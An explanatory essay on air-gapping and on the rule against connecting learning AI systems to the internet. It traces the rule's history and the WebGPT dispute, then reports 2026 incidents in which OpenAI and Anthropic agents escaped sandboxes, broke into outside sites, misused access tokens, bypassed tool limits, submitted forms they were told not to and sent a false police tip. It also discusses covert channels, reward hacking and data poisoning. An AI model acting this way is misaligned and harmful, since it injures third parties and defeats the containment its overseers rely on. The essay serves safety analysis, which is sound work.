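# Air-gapping and the rule against connecting self-learning AI systems to the internet: what it protects against and where it fails

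## What an air gap is and what counts as a self-learning AI system

An air gap is the physical separation of a computer or network from every other network. No cable or radio link connects it to an outside machine, so data enters or leaves only when a person carries it. Developers connected their models to the web, although writers on AI risk had long assumed that a system that learns would be air-gapped. Two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, withdrew live internet access (the ability to send requests to real outside sites) from much of their training and testing only in October 2026.

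A machine behind an air gap has no cable linking it to the internet, so there is no setting that someone could change to restore the link. People also use "cut off from the internet" to describe a machine whose access has only been switched off. That machine still has its cable and network card, and a setting in its own software or in a firewall on the network blocks the traffic. Anyone who can change that setting or find a mistake in it can restore the link.

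OpenAI's change falls on the software side of that line. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* quotes the company's decision to "conduct frontier model training with no internet access". According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, the company also conceded that complete isolation is not feasible, because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections. The Israeli news site ynet reported the same concession in *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו* ("Even the defences were not enough"), and added that the change applies to training and does not affect users' browsing through OpenAI's products.

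"Offline" is just as ambiguous. In OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, it describes a setting that has ChatGPT search web pages OpenAI has already indexed and stored, instead of the live web. The customer still reaches ChatGPT over the internet. Similarly, in offline training, a model under development gets tools and stored pages but no access to live sites.

The confusion irritates people who work on the problem. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* cites a post on X in which an anonymous OpenAI security engineer complained that almost everything he publishes there draws five to ten comments about his failure to secure the sandbox or to "just disconnect the model from the internet". He replied that training runs need many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers are constantly creating, changing and testing environments. That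 is a fair objection to air-gapping the whole laboratory, but a weaker one to cutting off only the model's route to the web, which is roughly what OpenAI has now set out to do.

### From software rule to physical gap

Engineers can isolate a program from the outside world in several ways. These can be ranked only very roughly from weak to strong, because sandboxes and virtual machines restrict what code can do on one computer, while the other measures restrict what passes between computers. Developers usually combine these measures.

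A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a model's code and actions run. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* describes it as an isolated virtual environment for running security tests or analysing unsafe code. Software enforces the restrictions by blocking attempts to open certain files, start certain programs or contact certain addresses. An action can still get through if no rule forbids it or if a flaw in the enforcing software allows it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a sandbox through such a flaw and went on to break into the AI platform Hugging Face. SecurityWeek reported that by August, OpenAI was requiring stronger sandboxes for all work that executes untrusted or model-written code.

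A virtual machine is a computer made of software, and developers often use one as a sandbox. It has its own operating system and what appear to be its own memory and disk, but it may share the physical processor with other virtual machines. To get out, a program has to defeat the software that divides up the hardware, which is generally a smaller target than a full operating system but can still have flaws. When OpenAI set agents to attack its own defences, they found flaws that let them escape virtual machines, Engadget reports. Agents also passed messages to one another by manipulating data in a processor's cache (its small, fast memory) and timing how long the data took to load. Security researchers call this a covert channel, which means deliberately sending information through something that wasn't built for communication. If the information leaks unintentionally, through timing, power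 use, heat or emissions, they call it a side channel. According to ynet, the researchers had asked for attacks, and in most of the communication tests they had pointed the agents towards likely channels or given them a method. The tests therefore show that the cache channel works, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a model would find it unprompted.

Network isolation uses firewalls, switches and routing rules to block traffic while leaving a physical link in place. The CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and issuers of website security certificates agree on common rules, accepts this for most purposes. Its *Latest Network and Certificate System Security Requirements* (2025) lists firewalls and software-defined networking among the permitted ways to separate networks. However, issuers must keep root systems, which hold the keys that all other certificates depend on, on physically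 separate networks.

Most isolated systems need some exceptions, and the list of services that such a system may still contact is its allowlist. NVIDIA's *Agent sandbox keeps inference prompts local no external calls* describes a typical mechanism, in which all outgoing requests must pass through a program called a proxy, which blocks every destination the operator has not declared. OpenAI described similar controls for its research supercomputers in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). An allowlist still lets through anything an intruder can make a listed service carry, which can be a lot, so the isolation is only as strong as the least secure service on the list. After July 2026 OpenAI reduced the connections available to its models but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard reports that OpenAI's own attacking agents then found vulnerabilities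 in "almost every one of these services" and gained limited forms of internet access through them.

A data diode restricts a connection through hardware instead of relying on a rule. *Data Diode*, a glossary entry from the US standards body NIST, defines it as a device that allows data to travel in one direction only. According to MITRE's *Directional Network Link*, engineers in industrial plants use diodes so that operators can read information from a safety system while nothing can travel back to interfere with it. A diode doesn't filter data moving in the permitted direction, so an outward-pointing diode can't stop secrets from leaving, and an inward-pointing one can't stop malicious files from entering.

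The official definition of an air gap is narrower than the popular idea. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, requires that the two systems have no physical connection and that any data passing between them be moved manually, under human control. His example is two computers on opposite sides of a room, with a person carrying a disk between them. The US government's Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS, 2015) adopted the wording unchanged. Under this definition, an air gap rules out automatic data transfer but still allows people to carry data across by hand.

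Shirey's wording doesn't clearly rule out radio links, which are arguably not physical connections. When members of the CA/Browser Forum discussed the definition in 2022, one proposal was to add "or wirelessly". In *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, Josefowitz (2022), of the browser company Opera, thought this might not go far enough, because a reader could take "no wireless connection" to include a radio turned off in software. He wanted a separation that nobody can overcome without physical manipulation that leaves evidence, such as a cable that shouldn't be there. The forum's present rules require physical and logical separation from all other systems, which is stricter than Shirey's definition, but they don't mention evidence.

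In an earlier message to the forum, *Definitions of Air Gapped and Offline Systems*, Tim (2017) pointed out that a system with no connection to the public internet may still be cabled to other machines with poor access controls. He proposed that the owner first identify a security perimeter, and call a system air-gapped only if nothing physically connects it to devices outside that perimeter and nobody can reach it from there. This matters for AI because large models train on many linked machines at once, and a gap around the whole cluster doesn't separate the machines within it.

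Commercial usage has greatly broadened the term "air gap." IBM's *What is an air gap?* includes "logical" and "cloud" air gaps alongside physical ones, though it describes those two as less secure. Under the stricter definition, they are forms of network isolation rather than air gaps.

In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI called "airgap" "an underspecified term" that underplays the compromises involved in systems as connected as AI services. The post is largely about protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run a copy. OpenAI acknowledged that people who call air gaps essential have a point, but computing infrastructure needs management, and management needs access. It therefore preferred "flexible network isolation", which lets AI systems work offline, apart from the internet and other untrusted networks.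 The post also contrasts weights with the keys of a root certificate authority or a cryptocurrency "cold wallet", which owners can keep off the internet, whereas nearly all the social value of weights comes from their use online.

The complaint about the word is fair, as IBM's three varieties illustrate. The argument from availability is strong for a model that serves customers but weaker for one in training, which needs a connection to its researchers but not necessarily to the web. By October 2026 OpenAI itself held that training and most evaluation do not require the live internet. The 2024 post also focuses on outsiders who break in and steal the weights, a form of exfiltration (the unauthorised removal of data). It barely covers the separate problem of a model that reaches outward on its own initiative.

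### Three positions of the same model

An AI system is self-learning if data or rewards are still changing its behaviour, whether in training or in use. The same model can learn from live users, learn by trial and reward, or be used after it has stopped learning, and an internet connection has a different effect in each case.

A company might let a chatbot keep learning from its customers. Each conversation leaves some data, perhaps a rating or a correction, which the training software uses to change the weights slightly, so the next day's customers talk to a slightly different model. Anyone who can type to the model has some influence over what it becomes, including people who want to make it worse. Because the model learns through this connection, cutting it stops the learning. A slower alternative is for the company to store the conversations, inspect them and train a copy of the model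 on them inside an isolated network, so that the model learns from people without a live link to them.

Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, works without users. The training software gives the model a task, such as finding a fact or repairing a program, and a browser or command line to do it with. The model issues a command, the environment runs it and returns the result, and the model issues another. A model that acts through tools in this way is called an agent. When the attempt ends, a grader scores it, and the software adjusts the model's weights to make the kinds of action that scored well more likely. This cycle repeats a very large number of times.

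With live internet access, each of those trials can be a real action on somebody else's website, taken by a model whose designers do not yet know how it will behave. The model can also earn its reward in a way the designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. If a forbidden route through an outside server raises the score, training makes the model more likely to take that route again. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that immediately after the Hugging Face incident it had stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet. Engadget reports that under the October rules, models can use browsers and code environments again, but only inside the boundary, where the browser opens stored pages that OpenAI calls an "offline world". The models can therefore continue learning by trial and error without access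 to outside sites.

Once training ends, the developer can freeze the weights. A frozen model no longer learns in the strict sense, but the text it reads stays in its working context for the length of the task and still shapes what it does next. Connecting such a model to the internet cannot change its weights, but it does change what the model can affect. For example, according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, Anthropic's agents exploited flaws in websites during internal tests in 2026, including some belonging to US government agencies, got round paywalls, and in one case sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a murder.

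An evaluation usually scores a model without changing its weights. Read literally, a rule that only barred connecting systems that are still learning would therefore not have covered Anthropic's tests, and probably not the OpenAI test that reached Hugging Face either. But learning and acting are hard to separate. Anthropic traced its agents' conduct partly to flawed training environments, which may have taught the models that finding loopholes earns rewards. If so, the models kept a habit from training after their weights were frozen.

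A frozen model is also the easiest one to put behind a real air gap. In *Securing Intelligence*, a report in MIT's repository, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue for running language models on isolated networks. Their concern is the opposite of Anthropic's, since they want to protect an organisation's data from cloud providers and its model from prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that the model reads). Mattermost, a vendor with a commercial interest in the question, explains in *Can Agentic AI Work in Air-Gapped Environments?* that even an agent can run wholly inside the gap if the owner installs the model, its tools and its document search there in advance.

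### What crosses the boundary

Even a perfectly air-gapped system needs things to go in and out to be useful. Training material, stored web pages, software updates and replacement parts all go in. People transfer the data and software on removable media, typically a USB drive that they carry from one computer to the other, as TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* describes. The carrier may not know everything that is on the drive.

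People run an AI system for its results, so those results have to come out. NIST defines a system's *logical perimeter*, in an entry taken from the same 2015 government glossary that repeats Shirey's definition, as extending to every user who receives output without reliable human review. According to the entry, the place where that review happens is commonly called an "air gap". By this definition, someone who reads a model's answers before a reviewer has seen them is inside the perimeter, however far away the computer is.

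People also cross the air gap to maintain and operate the machines. To guard against a lone insider, the CA/Browser Forum requires at least two authorised people for physical access to any root system. Physical signals such as heat, sound, light and stray radio emissions cross the gap without a cable or a person to carry them.

Shared hardware is the exception, because a true air gap deals with part of it. Machines on opposite sides of the gap have no processor in common. Two virtual machines on the same side may well share one, and if the aim is to keep an agent on one from communicating with an agent on the other, the two must be isolated within the same chip.

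## How the rule against internet access arose and lapsed

The rule against connecting a powerful AI system to the internet grew out of a debate about whether people could confine a machine smarter than themselves. No single writer originated the rule, and most of those in the debate doubted that confinement was possible.

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in the 1980s that people could confine a machine cleverer than themselves by surrounding it with physical barriers or strict rules and examining its results from outside. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house, with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, one hour for the masters is about 114 years for the prisoner,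 who has plenty of time to devise advice that looks helpful but also leads to release. Because the prisoner escapes by giving advice, disconnecting the machine from the internet wouldn't answer Vinge's objection. His story also depends heavily on the difference in speed, and we can learn little from it about a machine no cleverer than its keepers.

Vinge was more accurate about competition. He thought rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines. He also thought laws against building such machines would only ensure that someone else built them first.

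Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, encountered confinement mainly as an argument against his worries. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website for If Anyone Builds It, his book with Nate Soares, he recalls that around 2010 sceptics told him nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom, and that its builders would keep it in a box with trained gatekeepers. Yudkowsky had by then role-played a boxed AI and talked a human gatekeeper into releasing him, but his main reply was that a perfectly sealed AI would be useless. His account is one side's recollection, written long afterwards, but if it is right, the rule began partly as a reassurance from people who thought the danger was exaggerated.

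In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described two kinds of containment. Physical containment stops a system from affecting the world except through permitted outputs, and informational containment limits what those outputs may contain. He regarded both as temporary aids while people worked on giving the system the right goals.

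*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) collected more than 50 such measures and arranged them in four layers, modeled on those of a nuclear power station. Isolation from the outside world is only the third layer, after safe design and limits on the system's abilities. Turchin thought the layers together might contain an AI of roughly human ability if people used it sparingly, but would probably fail against a superintelligence.

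The physicist Max Tegmark (2023) stated the rule most bluntly in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an article for TIME magazine. He listed four things not to do with powerful AI: teach it to code, connect it to the internet, give it a public API (an interface that lets anyone's software use it), or start an arms race. He wrote that industry had already done all four. He called the list "conventional past wisdom", though most writers on the subject had thought isolation inadequate.

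Tegmark wanted to keep the system off the internet so that it would learn only the minimum it needed to help people, and not how to manipulate them or gain power. The rule is usually defended more as a way to limit what a system can send out than what it can take in. By April 2023, language models had already learned from huge quantities of web text, so disconnecting them then would have done little for Tegmark's purpose.

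### The argument premise by premise

The first of that case's four premises is that nobody knows in advance what a system that is still learning will be able to do. Developers can test today's model, but further training changes it. Turchin recounts that Yudkowsky compared a self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, because the better it becomes at improving itself, the faster it improves. The premise holds even without such acceleration, as long as a model might acquire a dangerous skill before anyone notices. That is a serious possibility for the largest new models but a remote one for a small model much like its predecessors.

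The system's aims may also be wrong. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people cannot specify an objective completely and correctly, and that a capable machine will pursue whatever they did specify. He quotes Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, as replying that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless someone builds it in. Russell answers that almost any objective gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve much once it is off. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a program clever enough to subvert society would understand the trouble it was causing. Russell grants that it might, but sees no reason why it would avoid causing that trouble if nobody had made avoiding it part of the objective.

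This dispute is about superintelligence, but the case for the rule against internet access doesn't depend on it. The rule is justified if a model's reward differs even slightly from what its designers intended and the model can raise its score by doing something harmful on the web.

On an isolated machine, a system with a mistaken aim may spoil an answer or delete some files, but on the internet it can also affect other people's computers and accounts. Turchin counts internet access, money and human help, along with problem-solving ability, among the things that make a system dangerous, and suggests that strength in one may make up for weakness in another. Vinge objected that a sufficiently clever machine would do its damage through its answers alone. Isolation may therefore not be enough, but a connection could still add to the danger, especially with a model that is not yet clever enough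 to persuade people to let it out.

The last premise is that release can't be undone. A developer can delete a model from its own computers but not from someone else's. Russell dismisses the reply that "we can always just switch it off", because a superintelligent system would have foreseen the attempt. For present systems, the premise holds only for some actions. Nobody can reliably recall stolen model weights, but an editor can reverse a change to Wikipedia in seconds.

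Repeated use increases the risk. Turchin gives the example of an oracle with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous error each time it is used. Over 1,000 uses, the chance of no disaster is (1 − 0.0001)^1,000, or about 90%. He concludes that people could tolerate an imperfectly safe system if they used it rarely. But the same formula gives about 37% for 10,000 uses and roughly 1 in 22,000 for 100,000 uses. These figures are only illustrative, because real errors are not independent and their probability wouldn't stay constant. Still, reinforcement learning consists of a very large number of attempts, so it doesn't meet Turchin's condition of rare use.

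If the four premises hold, a developer should keep a learning system off the internet until there is good evidence that it is safe. This conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that keeping the system offline is commercially viable. Yudkowsky in effect denied this when he replied to the sceptics that an AI with no effect on the world is worthless to the people who paid for it. He overstated the case, because an AI without live internet access can still answer questions and write programs. But a connected AI can do more, and developers soon had a working example of one.

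### WebGPT and the dispute over it

In December 2021, OpenAI published a version of its language model GPT-3 that could use the web. Nakano, Hilton, Balaji and colleagues (*WebGPT*, 2021) gave the model a question and a text-only browser, which it could use to search, follow links, scroll and collect quotations before writing an answer with references. They first trained it to copy people doing the same task. They then trained a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, and used its scores to improve the answers.

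The purpose was to make the model more truthful, and to some extent it worked. OpenAI reported that people preferred the best model's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. References also helped graders, who could check a claim against its source instead of having to know the subject.

The model had live access to the web both in training and in use, and Nakano and colleagues acknowledged the danger with a small example that illustrates the argument for the rule. If the model could fill in forms, they wrote, it might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. Reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behavior if the model stumbled on it, even if no human had demonstrated it.

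They nevertheless judged the risk "very low", because the model could only send queries to Microsoft's Bing search service and follow existing links, and because GPT-3 seemed far too weak to turn that limited access into something more. They cited a science-fiction novel, Max Harms's *Crystal Society*, for the possibility that a more capable system might. The first reason is good but incomplete. Following a link is supposed only to fetch a page, but on a badly built website it can change something, and OpenAI's announcement acknowledged that links "can have side-effects". The safety case therefore relied a good deal on the model's weakness.

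Nakano and colleagues didn't expect that to last. They wrote that as models became more capable, developers should face a heavier burden of proof before giving them web access, "even at train time". They suggested tripwire tests, which give a model a chance to misbehave so that developers can catch the tendency early. OpenAI added that it was working on internal safeguards.

Some readers on AI risk forums were appalled. One commentator called keeping an AI off the internet the most basic precaution, and complained that OpenAI hadn't even pretended to take it. A more measured critic agreed that GPT-3 was harmless but thought reinforcement learning on the live web was close to the worst direction the field could take. The critic argued that it would reward models for acting on their own initiative where their actions had permanent effects and people could hardly supervise them, and that other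 developers would copy the approach.

One of WebGPT's project leads replied that as models improve, they need less and less access to do harm, so only severe restrictions would make research much safer, and those would also make it very expensive. He preferred to discover problems while the stakes were low, though he thought training models on tasks that require changing the outside world would cross a clear line. Another defender argued that a less intelligent model with more tools was better than a more intelligent one with fewer, because intelligence was the main source of danger. He added that if a laboratory relied on isolation to contain a hostile AI, a single leak would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

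The critic found the project lead's reasoning strange, because if even a little access is dangerous, that looks like a reason to restrict it more. He also thought that moderate restrictions had some value, because they made it harder for a model to learn how to manipulate people. The defenders did have a point about this particular model, since reinforcement learning, the part of the project that most alarmed its critics, contributed least to its success. Nakano and colleagues got their best results by training the model to copy human demonstrations and then choosing the best of 64 attempts at each question. People preferred the reinforcement-learning model to the one that only copied demonstrations just 58% of the time, and combining reinforcement learning with the best-of-64 method added little.

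Later events support parts of both positions. The Hugging Face break-in, and the loophole-seeking that Anthropic partly blamed on its training environments, resemble what the critic feared. The weaknesses that OpenAI's attacking agents found in its remaining connections fit the project lead's argument. He had hoped to find the problems while the stakes were low, but that did not happen, or not in time to prevent real intrusions.

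### Chatbots and browsing agents

AI products with web access reached the public in 2023. The actor George Takei, in *Four Don't Dos That We Already Did With AI*, a commentary on Tegmark's list, dates ChatGPT's connection to 23 March of that year, when it began to draw on outside databases and the web. Takei overstated this access when he described it as equal to anyone else's on the web, because a program that reads pages can't do everything a person with accounts and a credit card can. ChatGPT also did not learn from its browsing as it went along. The 2023 products broke the rule as Tegmark stated it, but WebGPT had already broken the stricter rule about systems still in training.

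Developers most readily gave usefulness as their reason for connecting AI systems to the internet. The World Economic Forum's *ChatGPT’s web search and the path to AI agents* (2023) singled out web search as a tool with "huge impacts" on what an AI system can do. In its documentation, OpenAI now gives the reason as up-to-date information with cited sources. This is a convincing reason to connect a finished product that people ask about the news, but a less convincing one to connect a model in training, which can often learn as much from a stored copy of a page as from the live one. OpenAI switched to stored copies for training in October 2026.

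Competition pushed in the same direction. Google still had more than 90% of the search market in October 2023, but Fortune (2023) already raised the possibility that people would come to treat it as a mere plug-in to better interfaces. TheZvi's newsletter *AI #12* passed on a list of eight things that Google's chatbot Bard could supposedly do and ChatGPT could not. Searching the internet came first, and the newsletter's only objection to that item was that ChatGPT could do it too. By this time, the lack of an internet connection counted as a product defect. Tegmark believed that the leaders of the AI companies meant well but could not resist the commercial and geopolitical pressure, and that no company could pause alone.

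Competition helps explain why companies released products with internet access, but it is a weaker justification for releasing them. It also explains WebGPT less well, because WebGPT was a research prototype. Facebook researchers had connected a conversational model to a search engine some months earlier, but nobody was losing customers as a result.

In 2025 AI developers gave up the restriction that had made WebGPT look safe. Nakano and colleagues had kept that model from filling in forms, but people now wanted agents because they could do so. In January OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf, clicking buttons and typing into forms. Other companies offered similar products. Operator handed control back to the user for sensitive steps such as entering payment details, so its safeguards relied on the agent's behaviour and the user's attention rather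 than on restricting the connection.

By 2026 web access was routine. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for software developers, describes web access for the company's GPT-6 Astra model and lists live access as one of several settings. In what OpenAI calls "agentic" search, the model manages the search process itself.

The argument that the models were too weak to be dangerous no longer held. It had been reasonable for GPT-3, but the WebGPT paper had said plainly that it would not stay reasonable. The paper called for a heavier burden of proof, which should have led OpenAI to tighten access before its models could break into other companies' systems. The main tightening came after the Hugging Face break-in.

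### Whether developers ever followed the rule

Some evidence suggests that developers did feel at least loosely bound by the rule. Nakano and colleagues justified live access under its own heading, citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They probably wouldn't have done so if they had thought the precaution irrelevant. They also withheld the most dangerous tools.

Yudkowsky's website If Anyone Builds It criticizes laboratories for making every effort to connect their AIs to the internet, but it also says that they do not give AIs internet access during training. So even a severe critic of the industry believed that developers were keeping the part of the rule that concerned learning. This was wrong as a general statement, because WebGPT had live access during training in 2021. OpenAI also withdrew such access in 2026, which implies that its models had previously had it.

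The evidence on the other side is stronger. None of the texts from Vinge to Tegmark records a developer promising to keep its models offline. *WebGPT* cites experiments from 2017 and 2018 in which researchers trained programs to control web browsers, and mentions no rule against this. Turchin warned in 2021 that some developers might not box their systems, out of neglect or bad intentions, and that the cost and complexity of boxing would make an AI less useful. He was describing a measure he hoped people would adopt. Once there was a profitable use for web access, developers began giving it to their models within a couple of years, and no company seems to have accused another of breaking an agreement.

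The rule was therefore mainly an expectation among people who wrote about AI risk. Developers had at most a weaker convention of giving reasons before connecting a model, and reasons became easier to give as the products became more valuable.

The writers may be partly responsible for this. They had spent years showing that a box could not hold a superintelligence, and had paid much less attention to whether one could usefully hold something weaker. During the WebGPT dispute, one forum contributor complained that this dismissal of partial solutions had left the laboratories under no pressure to contain their models at all. The contributor asked only that laboratories run the models in virtual machines, limit the kinds of request the models could send, and publish their reasons for believing that nothing could leak out.

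## What isolation protects against

Isolation helps prevent an AI system from acting on other people's computers or spreading to them. It also helps prevent outsiders from stealing the system or corrupting what it learns. Each of these harms takes several steps, and isolation usually blocks only one or two of them, so anyone relying on it needs to know which steps it doesn't block.

### Actions on other people's websites

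When an agent fills in a form on a website, the model writes a command, its tools turn the command into a request, the network carries the request to a server, and the server acts on it. Isolation removes the network connection, so no outside server receives anything. The model may still write the command, and the developer can read it afterwards in the transcript (the saved record of what the model read and did).

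On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a report on cases in which its Claude models' requests had reached the internet, including some in tests where the company had deliberately enabled internet access. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* lists four types of unintended behaviour. The models exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms they should not have, and got round restrictions on certain public data. They also used free link-shortening services to evade length limits on some of Anthropic's web-fetching tools, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

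In the most technical case, a university's public analysis tool returned an error while Claude Mythos Preview was using it. The model found a badly written script on the university's server, read its code, and used a flaw in it to run commands and finish the calculation. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 was looking for property data that a local government charges for. The government's online map was sending working access tokens (strings of characters that a server accepts as proof of permission) to every visitor's browser, and the model used them to query the map's server directly.

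Search Engine Journal reports that an unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Claude Haiku 4.5, told to stop before the final submission of a form, submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page. Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour in the report to persistence, meaning that models worked around obstacles instead of stopping, and noted that many cases began with an unclear or impossible task. The cases are therefore poor evidence that a system was trying to escape, but better evidence for isolation, which blocks a request whatever the reason for it.

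The clearest example is a false police tip invented by Haiku 4.5. On 18 July, the model was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to Anthropic, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. One of those pages belonged to the Philadelphia police and asked for information about an unsolved homicide. The model submitted a form saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. The page described no suspect. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

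An instruction of that kind covers only the actions its author thought of, while a missing network route also covers the rest, because a form on a stored copy of the page cannot be submitted anywhere. Haiku is also one of Anthropic's smaller models, so the case is evidence against the idea that only the most capable systems need a boundary. OpenAI's WebGPT team had kept a much weaker model away from forms in 2021 because it feared something like this.

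Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The company wrote that the cases it had identified so far "had minimal real-world impact", and outside evidence fits that description. A spam filter stopped the tip before any investigator saw it. The State Department disclosed that Anthropic's agents had also sent it 20 visa applications, all incomplete. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* quotes a spokesman as saying that the department processed none of them. In both cases, though, the recipient's filter or the gaps in the form limited the damage.

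Anthropic investigated itself, deciding which transcripts to scan, what counted as a case and how serious each one was. It withheld the names of most of the organisations, saying some of them had asked it to. It also didn't disclose how many incidents it had found, according to *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn*, a Vietnamese article based on the Washington Post's reporting. Without that number, or the number of runs Anthropic examined, nobody outside the company can work out how often its models behave like this. In the same article, Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety organisation Nightingale Collective, calls the disclosures insufficient and asks for a deeper inquiry into the causes.

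Anthropic began the same review in July by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which internet access was supposed to be off. It found three break-ins at real organisations. In August, SecurityWeek reports, it found a fourth, dating from January, in a batch of transcripts that the scan had left out. The evaluation organisation METR is now investigating the break-ins independently, under an agreement that Anthropic announced in September. No comparable outside inquiry into the October cases has been announced. The police and the State Department have confirmed the parts that involve them, but Anthropic is the only source for what happened with the university server and the map tokens.

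### Copies and borrowed computers

A model that copied itself to an outside machine would be much harder to stop than one that sent a false form. To copy itself, the model would have to read its own weights, send them across the network, and run them on a powerful enough computer. Isolation blocks the transfer fairly well because the weights are large.

A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes. An ordinary connection of 100 megabits per second would transfer the weights in about 44 hours. A faulty boundary that leaked only a thousand bits per second would take about 500 years to let them out, but would let out a hundred-character password in less than a second. Imperfect isolation can therefore contain a large model's weights while letting out a password or a short message asking someone for help.

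Nothing in Anthropic's October report resembles self-copying. To the company's knowledge, none of the cases involved its internal systems at all.

Isolation also keeps a system from using other people's computers, because it can reach only those of its developer. In the university case, a very small example, Mythos Preview finished its calculation by running commands that the server's owner had never meant to accept. On a larger scale, a system might rent or break into many machines and keep running there after its developer had switched off the original.

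But those computers may be among the most powerful in the world, and they are inside the boundary with the model. In one of its risk reports, Anthropic considers a model that uses its tools and permissions inside an organisation to exploit or tamper with that organisation's systems. Cutting the internet connection does little to reduce this danger. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how it might look at an AI company, where models now write much of the code that researchers use to build the next models. A model could alter figures, hide an inconvenient result or steer researchers towards dead ends without an outside connection.

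This is still mostly a worry about the future. In controlled simulations, Anthropic has observed agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript, which it presents as concrete examples of otherwise abstract threats. Because researchers build such scenarios to provoke misconduct, the results are better evidence that models can behave this way than of how often they would in ordinary work.

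### Thieves and saboteurs

An outsider who wants to steal a model has to reach a machine that stores the weights, get permission to read them, and bring the data back out. Isolation blocks the first and last steps. A true air gap helps more against this threat than against any other, because an outsider who steals a password still cannot connect to the machine that accepts it.

Isolation doesn't stop employees, because they don't need to connect from outside. Transformer lists insiders among the biggest worries about models that companies use only internally. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, without the restrictions built into the public ones, and a malicious employee might get such a model to hand over its own weights or plan a cyberattack. The size of the weights is also much less of an obstacle to a person than to a slow leak, because two terabytes fit on a pocket-sized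 drive. Stopping insiders requires other defences, such as rules that require two people to be present, limits on who can read the weights, and searches at the door.

Someone who wanted to sabotage a model could instead change its training software, its data or the grader that assigns rewards. Isolation keeps a stranger from logging in to do this, but it doesn't ensure that the software and data staff bring in are sound.

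### Bad lessons from outside

Users can corrupt a chatbot that learns from them without breaking into it. On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from its conversations, on Twitter and other services. Users found that it would repeat whatever they told it to, and some worked together to feed it racist and sexist remarks. It was soon praising Hitler and insulting feminists, and Microsoft withdrew it after about 16 hours.

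Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness the company had overlooked, and wrote that Microsoft had tested Tay with varied groups of users before release. Some 40 million people in China were by then using the company's earlier chatbot, XiaoIce, without a similar disaster, which had encouraged Microsoft to try the idea elsewhere.

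Tay is weaker evidence about learning than is often assumed, because many of its worst posts were plain repetition, which needs no learning, and Microsoft didn't publish enough for outsiders to tell which posts came from learning. Tay does show how quickly strangers will try to corrupt a system that is open to them. Isolating Tay from the internet would have stopped them completely, but it would also have kept Tay from talking with the public, which was its only purpose. A week after taking Tay offline, Microsoft accidentally put it back on Twitter during testing and had to withdraw it again.

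Modern language models learn mostly from text that developers have collected beforehand, so an attacker can try to plant malicious text in the collection, which is called data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, measured how many poisoned documents an attack needs. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionately more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into that text, each with a trigger phrase just before a stretch of random words. They wanted the model to behave normally until the phrase appeared in its input, and then to produce gibberish.

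Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training data worked on models of every size tested, but adding 100 did not work reliably. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of its training text. If the number of documents needed is roughly constant, the attack becomes relatively easier as training sets grow, because there are more places to hide the poisoned documents. Many people had assumed that an attacker would have to control some percentage of the data, which would make the attack impractical as models grew.

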